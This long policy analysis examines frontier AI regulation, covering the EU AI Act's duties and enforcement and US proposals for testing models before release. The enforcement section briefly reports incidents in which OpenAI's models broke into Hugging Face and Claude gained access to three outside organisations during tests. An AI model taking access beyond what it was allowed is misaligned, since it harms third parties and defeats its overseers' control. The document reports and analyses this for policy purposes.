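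TechNet opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. Both were responding to a summer version that would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This change addresses much of the Chamber's objection but gives the industry considerable influence over who may audit AI companies.

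The trade associations' joint letter argued that audits need certified professionals, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to compulsory audits in California, where legislators had also cut audit clauses from bills on health care and companion chatbots. The two new laws start to build that framework, but auditors will not hire and train staff until they have clients, and so far only Illinois guarantees them any. Its audit requirement takes effect the day California's criteria are due, so the first auditors will probably have to start before California has recognised any of them.

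## The European Union's duties for the most capable models

The European Union's duties for developers of the most capable models have applied since August 2025, whereas Illinois's first compulsory audits begin in 2028. Developers must start meeting the EU duties before a model goes on sale. But much of the detail, including the requirement for outside evaluators, is in a voluntary code of practice.

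### A binding Act and a voluntary Code

The AI Act is the binding law, and it sets a few extra duties for these models. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider (usually the developer that offers the model in Europe) to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce "possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article does not require independent evaluators or set a level of acceptable risk.

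The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in these gaps. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises the developers. Independent experts drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025. A company can sign the Code and rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. Otherwise, the duties in Article 55 still apply in full, and the company must convince the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

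Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

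### From the computing threshold to the report

The duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the Act's threshold.

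The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. The power to designate smaller models deals with part of Governor Newsom's objection to size thresholds, but it covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biology system would still be outside the rules.

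A signatory then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three largely concern misuse. For the first two, the signatory asks whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they could do, so the Code covers experts as well as novices. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The signatory must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios for the risks it finds.

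The Act counts only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models as systemic. Small apps could digitally undress people in photographs before Grok could, so the duties probably don't cover that kind of abuse. The European case over Grok's images is under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

The signatory next evaluates the model. The Code requires testers to draw out the model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that these methods must match the capabilities of potential misusers, and lists fine-tuning, extra tools and more computing time as examples. For an open-weight model, this suggests a test like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, and measuring how often the unaltered model refuses would not be enough. The signatory then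 combines the results with its scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leaves a safety margin for error. Under the Code, it may release the model only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. The company therefore sets the tiers and also judges whether the model meets the condition for release.

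Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a report that describes the model, the tests and the safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. For its most capable models, the signatory must update the report at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the signatory to wait for the AI Office to read the report or approve the release.

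### When outsiders must test the model

Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The company has to show that the new model scores no higher on tests of the dangerous abilities in question, raises no materially different scenarios, and has no known feature that would make it more dangerous. The second applies when the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It may then go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

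Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good security. The company must give them adequate time, information and access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is much more access than most outside evaluators had at the end of 2025. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass their tests.

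The second exception could matter a great deal because good evaluators are scarce. A company that starts its search late, or offers terms no serious evaluator would accept, might end up exempt from the requirement. The requirement to search early is meant to prevent this, but only the AI Office can check whether the company made a real effort.

### Restricting, withdrawing and fining

The Commission has no routine power to delay a launch. Its strongest powers are in Article 93 of the AI Act, under which it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The wording might allow the Commission to act against a release it knows is coming, but it would need to learn of the danger before the report due at launch.

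The AI Office can ask for documents and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the provider's online service or by other means, including source code. The Office can also investigate a systemic risk directly, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts. Before requesting a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company makes in those talks binding.

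A company can be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, whereas the maximum in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million.

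A recall works well for a hosted model, which the company can turn off, but a recall of an open-weight model would remove only the official copy.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that legislators had postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but had not changed the date for frontier models.

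The AI Office's evaluation unit began with 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. All three topics matter for misuse, and questions about monitoring would have been relevant to the surveillance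 and propaganda accounts that Anthropic was slow to find.

The cases furthest along concern malfunctions. In incidents disclosed in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Claude gained access to three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

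By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that it may do so in December or January (cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced a fine or a recall under these rules, although in September one of its spokesmen mentioned recalls as an option for extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

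Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the July incidents. Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a test is research, but that argument would be much weaker for any model already on sale at the time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply to models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others. Even if the exclusion covers tests before launch, a company that launches a model without testing it properly would be in breach from the day of the launch.

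### The rules applied to Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 went on general sale on 22 September 2026, seven weeks after enforcement began. Given its ability, the model almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Anthropic signed the Code, so it would have had to notify the Commission and go through each step for any release in Europe.

For biology, Anthropic's two thresholds serve as the tiers. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower one but not the higher one, for novel weapons, so one tier remained above the model, as the Code requires. That tier may not be measurable, however. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in November that Anthropic had never specified what result would place a model above the higher threshold. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the missing criterion and, if the answer was poor, evaluate the model itself.

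Hacking tests would have to resemble what capable attackers do. GTG-1002 had split its intrusions into small jobs a year earlier, so a test that sent Opus 5.5 only openly malicious requests would not satisfy the Code.

Anthropic listed METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested Opus 5.5. The requirement for outside testing applies to each risk separately, so the AI Office would need to know whether outsiders also covered hacking and manipulation. For any risk they had not covered, Anthropic could have tried to use the first exception. Anthropic reasoned similarly about novel weapons, relying partly on how little Opus 5.5 differed from Mythos 5.1, but the exception would also require Opus 5.5 to score no higher than Mythos 5.1.

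The full report was due on 22 September or, with an interim report and the maximum extension, on 13 October. If the AI Office had then disagreed with Anthropic about the risk, it would have had to ask questions, perhaps run its own evaluation, and hold a dialogue while customers kept using the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, less than four weeks after the latest due date. The inquiry into the July incidents has taken more than four months without reaching formal proceedings, so any action against Opus 5.5 would probably have come after its successor was on sale.

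### Too vague to bind, or too slow to help

Supporters of strict rules complain that developers assess themselves. According to Uuk, three policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market.

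The duties do depend on self-declaration. The Act requires "adequate" security and "state of the art" tests without defining either, and the Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. But vague words can still bind a company if a regulator is willing to reject its answers, as the AI Office did when OpenAI and Anthropic sent their voluntary documents. General wording also stays useful for longer than a named test, since the UK AI Security Institute has had to replace its hacking tests repeatedly. However, the AI Office has not yet publicly explained what would have been sufficient, so other companies can't learn much from the rejection.

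Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty comes from the same vagueness. A company that could be fined 3% of its turnover has good reason to want to know in advance what counts as adequate. Some companies may respond by releasing models late in Europe or not at all. Meta withheld multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but these duties did not yet apply, and the main dispute was over data protection.

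The clearest restrictions on European access in 2026 came from the United States. The American government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Code could still slow a launch if a company waited until the model was finished to look for evaluators, but a company that started during training could do most of the work without a delay.

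The criticism that the duties don't prevent misuse has more support. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the bird flu researcher used. The duties also do little about a capable open model once people have copied it, and a criminal outside Europe can use a version that the developer never offered in Europe.

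For new hosted models, the rules could prevent more misuse. The Code requires companies to keep monitoring a model after release, and the AI Office can demand to see how they do it. Anthropic took months to notice some of the customers using its models for propaganda and surveillance. Pressure to find them sooner would probably reduce that misuse more than another test before launch would. To apply that pressure, the AI Office would have to assign some of its small staff to misuse, while the incidents it is handling now don't involve anyone misusing a model.

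## Testing before release in the United States: the voluntary order and the bills to make it compulsory

American federal law does not require a developer to let anyone test a frontier model before release. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements with the companies, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a second voluntary scheme for models with strong hacking ability. Several bills and proposals would make testing compulsory, but they differ on who would do the testing, and only some would let officials stop a release.

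### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Commerce Department's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The centre had been called CAISI since 2025, but by October 2026 it had changed its name again, and its NIST web page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The centre announced on 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

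Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, as they do with the British institute. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. But the announcement describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can still release a model unchanged after a worrying result. The announcement gives the number of evaluations but not how many led to a change.

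The centre also has conflicting duties. It leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. NIST also expects it to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency had a similar conflict, both promoting nuclear reactors and judging their safety. The conflict at the centre matters less while testing is voluntary, but it would matter a great deal if the centre could decide which American products may go on sale.

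### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced it would hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the voluntary testing scheme.

The voluntary order begins with a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can hack. The agencies use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy has some practical value, because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. The threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas the state laws and the EU's AI Act start from the computing power used in training. The order could therefore cover a small model that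 was unusually good at hacking, the kind that Governor Newsom complained California's bill would miss.

The director of the NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, then makes the main decision, which is what models the scheme covers. The director has to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others, but doesn't need their agreement. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, on setting up the scheme, even though NIST's centre has been testing these models since 2024.

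A developer that takes part can ask during development whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered three would still be within the order's terms. The period ends when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't say how long they should have it before the public does.

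An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. A company that waited 30 days would lose roughly 14% to 25% of that lead, and one that waited 90 days would lose roughly 40% to 75%. The real loss would be smaller because some of the wait would overlap with the company's own testing, but a developer would still have reason to accept 30 days and resist 90. Thirty days is enough for simulated break-ins like those the institute runs. It would be far too short for a laboratory trial of biological uplift, though the order includes no such trial.

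The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing. The order also directs officials to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse may prove as useful as the tests, because the Glasswing partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them.

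The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't turn the voluntary scheme into a licensing requirement on their own. But the clause doesn't bind Congress or remove the government's powers under other laws. Later that month, the government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

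The scheme covers only one kind of misuse, hacking. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to a virologist, or an image generator that made fake nudes from photographs of people.

### What is known of the August framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, quotes a White House official as saying that talks about next steps had begun. But the White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

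The order requires a classified benchmark, but it doesn't require the framework to be secret. Without revealing any test questions, the framework could explain who may ask for a test, what the government promises to keep confidential and how it chooses partners. Outsiders who can't read the framework don't know what a company agrees to when it takes part, or what the NSA does after finding that a model is dangerous. Customers therefore learn very little from hearing that a model went through federal testing.

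### Proposals to make testing compulsory

The proposals differ most in what happens after a bad result. Some would require only that someone examine the systems. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Like the yearly audit in Illinois, these audits would run on a fixed schedule rather than being tied to model releases.

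The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which could delay the Illinois audits due to start in 2028. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

Drafters in June also produced a design that would require CAISI to test models before release but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, it would lose its chance to test the model, and the developer could release it. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that if CAISI had too few staff to test a model in time, the release could go ahead just as if CAISI had found nothing wrong.

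Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these proposals, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. A company that deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill makes release conditional only on taking part, so a developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could still launch, unless Congress later passed something stricter.

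The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had reached the House by July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. The Illinois law shows, however, that a comprehensive framework doesn't necessarily set conditions for releasing a model.

In September, senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were discussing a power to block releases. According to The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026), the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Under one version, the commerce secretary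 could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. President Trump's opposition to regulation had made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

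Two proposals came after the talks stalled. One is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November that names no author. It would give NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to create a scale of AI hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, and check the safeguards while a model was still in development. METR's staff do something similar at Anthropic, but only by invitation.

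The framework doesn't say what happens if an examiner objects to a release. Its clearest penalties apply to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability for the harm. The hazard scale would at least fill a gap in the Illinois law, which lets each company set its own thresholds.

The other proposal came from Microsoft on 8 December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that government testing before release should be mandatory "at the true frontier", where a model's abilities may be new and the government may hold sensitive data that private testers lack. Companies and independent assessors would run other tests. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the plan, officials would have the power to halt frontier releases by mid-2027. Congress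 would have to move quickly to meet that date, because its negotiators had not published a text.

| Scheme | Trigger | Tester | Power to stop a release | Deadline | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Secret hacking threshold, applied by the NSA's director | Federal government | None | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | In force, voluntary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Department of Energy | Only if the developer does not take part | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment | Introduced September 2025 |
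| June 2026 design | Frontier models | CAISI | None | CAISI loses its turn if late | Draft |
| Senate talks | Most advanced capabilities | Disputed | Yes, subject to challenge in court | None published | Stalled in September 2026 |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Most advanced models, sorted by hazard level | Examiners inside the company | None stated | Hazard scale within six months | Proposal, November 2026 |
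| Microsoft | Models at the "true frontier" | Government, alongside companies and independent assessors | Yes | Mid-2027 | Proposal, December 2026 |

A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would instead apply after release, allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The bill would not delay launches but, like a recall under the EU's AI Act, it would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

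### Too few testers

The most practical objection to compulsory testing is that the government lacks the staff to do it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, calls the Commerce Department's testing division "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader.

By its own figures, the centre signed its first agreements in August 2024 and had completed just over 40 evaluations by early May 2026, or about two a month. Suppose the law required a test of every frontier model, and five developers each released one every two months. The centre would have to do 30 tests a year, but at its past rate it could do only about 24. After two years, 12 models would be waiting, and a company that joined the queue would wait six months. If developers could instead release a model whenever the centre was late, nobody would wait, but one model in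 five would go out untested.

The 40 evaluations probably varied a lot in depth, so the true capacity could be higher or lower. But the example shows that Congress has to choose between a rule with no time limit, under which a shortage of staff delays releases, and a rule with a time limit, under which some tests don't get done.

Testing fewer models would reduce the load. Microsoft would reserve compulsory government tests for what it calls frontier-defining models. If there were ten of those a year, the same staff could spend more than twice as long on each. But somebody would have to decide which models advance the frontier before anyone had tested them thoroughly. A quick screening test could do this for hacking, much as the classified benchmark is supposed to. It would be less reliable for biology, where written tests have been a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

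The government could also use outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal concerns the NSA's benchmark but would suit a compulsory scheme equally well.

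Funding is easier to get than skilled testers, because the developers want to hire the testers too. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, which in return works to target dates. AI developers could pay similar fees, and even several million dollars would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Fees can make a regulator too anxious to please the companies that fund it, but this danger is smaller if companies can't choose their regulator.

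The lack of staff is a good reason to begin with few models and a fixed time limit. Using it to argue against having any requirement is circular, because Congress is unlikely to pay for a large testing agency while testing remains optional.

### A release gate as prior restraint

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require people to get official permission before publishing something. A developer could argue that a model's weights and answers are speech, and that a power to block their release is therefore unconstitutional.

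The encryption disputes of the 1990s give the argument some support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was expression and that requiring a licence to export it was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the courts never finally settled the question.

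The panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of model weights for that purpose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A rule against releasing a model because it can break into computers looks much more like *Corley* than the first case.

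The strength of the objection depends on what the law forbids. A duty to let officials test a model doesn't stop anyone from publishing anything, so it is hardly a prior restraint. A temporary hold on a paid online service mainly restricts a commercial product. A ban on publishing weights is the most vulnerable to challenge, since researchers share weights as part of scientific work, and the ban would be permanent in practice if the model never passed testing. But requiring a model to pass before release also matters most for weights, because publishing them can't be undone.

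The risk to speech also depends on what the testers look for. It is much greater when they test how well a model persuades people about politics than when they test whether it can exploit software flaws, because an official who could block a model for being too persuasive could block one for promoting views the official considers wrong. The EU's code of practice requires companies to consider harmful manipulation but leaves the judgement to them. An American law that let officials block models would be much safer, both in court and in practice, if it left persuasion out. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* does so by limiting its examiners to national security and excluding content moderation.

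Procedural rules can address some of the remaining concerns. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system and held that under any such system the censor must act quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. Under the Senate negotiators' idea, a company could reportedly challenge a decision in court, which seems to leave it to the company to sue. A more cautious law would let the government delay a model's release for, say, 14 days, after which officials would have to persuade a judge or let the release go ahead. That would also limit the damage from a mistaken decision, although a judge would need technical help to understand the evidence.

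### What the large companies would gain

Rules that established companies support often protect them from competitors, and several of the largest AI companies now support compulsory testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supported it since June, and Microsoft now does too. In *AI safety can't wait*, a post introducing the company's paper, Microsoft's president, Smith (2026), warns that technology is moving faster than society's ability to keep the public safe.

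OpenAI's position is similar but less definite. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment and to adopt "harmonized frameworks" for the leading laboratories. It also proposed a legal duty on developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI was clearly trying to shape the law while members of Congress were writing it. The company published its first blueprint, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders and the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

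Reuters, in its report on the Senate talks, named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. A rule that applied only to such models might therefore delay Microsoft's rivals and leave its own models alone. But Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, so a delay to OpenAI's models would cost it something too. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company also wants a law requiring cloud providers to check the identity of customers who use AI models. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers and could absorb the cost of such checks more easily than a small competitor.

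Anthropic and OpenAI would certainly face the tests, but they could also benefit from a compulsory scheme. They already submit models to government testers, so it would add less work for them than for a company that has avoided testing. A single national standard would spare them from dealing with several states. Each could also be more cautious without worrying that the other would launch first. The public would share this last benefit, because competition is a large part of why companies hurry their safety tests.

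A fixed delay hurts smaller companies more. Suppose a start-up has $120 million left and spends $20 million a month. A 30-day wait uses up a sixth of the time it has to find customers or new investors. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue may lose more money during the same wait, but it won't go bankrupt. Capability thresholds help only partly, since a start-up with a dangerous model would and should be covered. A law could help such start-ups by making the tests free and testing their models first.

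The companies' interest in these rules is a reason to examine the terms, particularly whether the companies would accept ones that disadvantage them, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits and for standards set by the government rather than the companies (ARI, 2026). It also asked that states keep the right to pass stricter laws, which conflicts with the Senate draft that would have overridden state laws. A federal law that replaced the Illinois audit with a test that can't stop anything would benefit the largest developers and leave everyone else worse off.

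### Secret decisions and political pressure

An official who can block a product worth billions of dollars can also use that power to punish a company for its politics, reward a friend or extract a favour. This risk has become more pressing as the testing centre has moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS NewsHour's *AP sources* (2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its research, as NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) notes.

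None of this proves that anyone changed a test result for political reasons. Presidents are also entitled to direct most federal agencies, and a White House that took AI risks seriously might well want its best testers nearby. But if a centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has interfered.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the executive order, the NSA's director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with relevant expertise can catch an error. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hospital group that the government left off the list would get the best defensive tools later than its competitors, without learning why. It couldn't sue under the order, which expressly creates no enforceable rights. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does, such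 as running critical infrastructure.

The NSA has a conflict of interest as well. Part of its work is breaking into foreign networks, and an unknown software flaw is useful for that only until someone fixes it. Under the order, the government can have a powerful hacking model for up to 30 days before it goes to the partners who would use it to repair their software. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models, but those limits aren't public.

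Outside assessors would make technical mistakes less likely but would do less about political pressure, because the research centres the Federation proposes get their money and contracts from the same government. More useful protections would be a director with a fixed term, a published list of the risks that can justify a hold, written reasons for the company, and a judge who can read the classified evidence in private. The government could also publish how many models it has tested, delayed and cleared without revealing anything about the tests.

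Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed a federal testing role as part of a wider framework for AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The head of such a programme will at some point answer to a president whom half the country distrusts, so its protections have to satisfy people who expect their opponents to control it.

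Defenders of compulsory testing can answer concerns about officials abusing their power by pointing out that the government can already put pressure on developers without a testing law. It restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, and it is a large customer whose goodwill companies want to keep. Under a voluntary scheme, an official can phone a company to ask for a delay, and the company may agree without ever telling anyone. A statute could set out when officials may delay a release, for how long and on what evidence, and let the company challenge the decision in court. Such a statute could increase or reduce the government's power over developers, depending largely on whether it also bars informal pressure.
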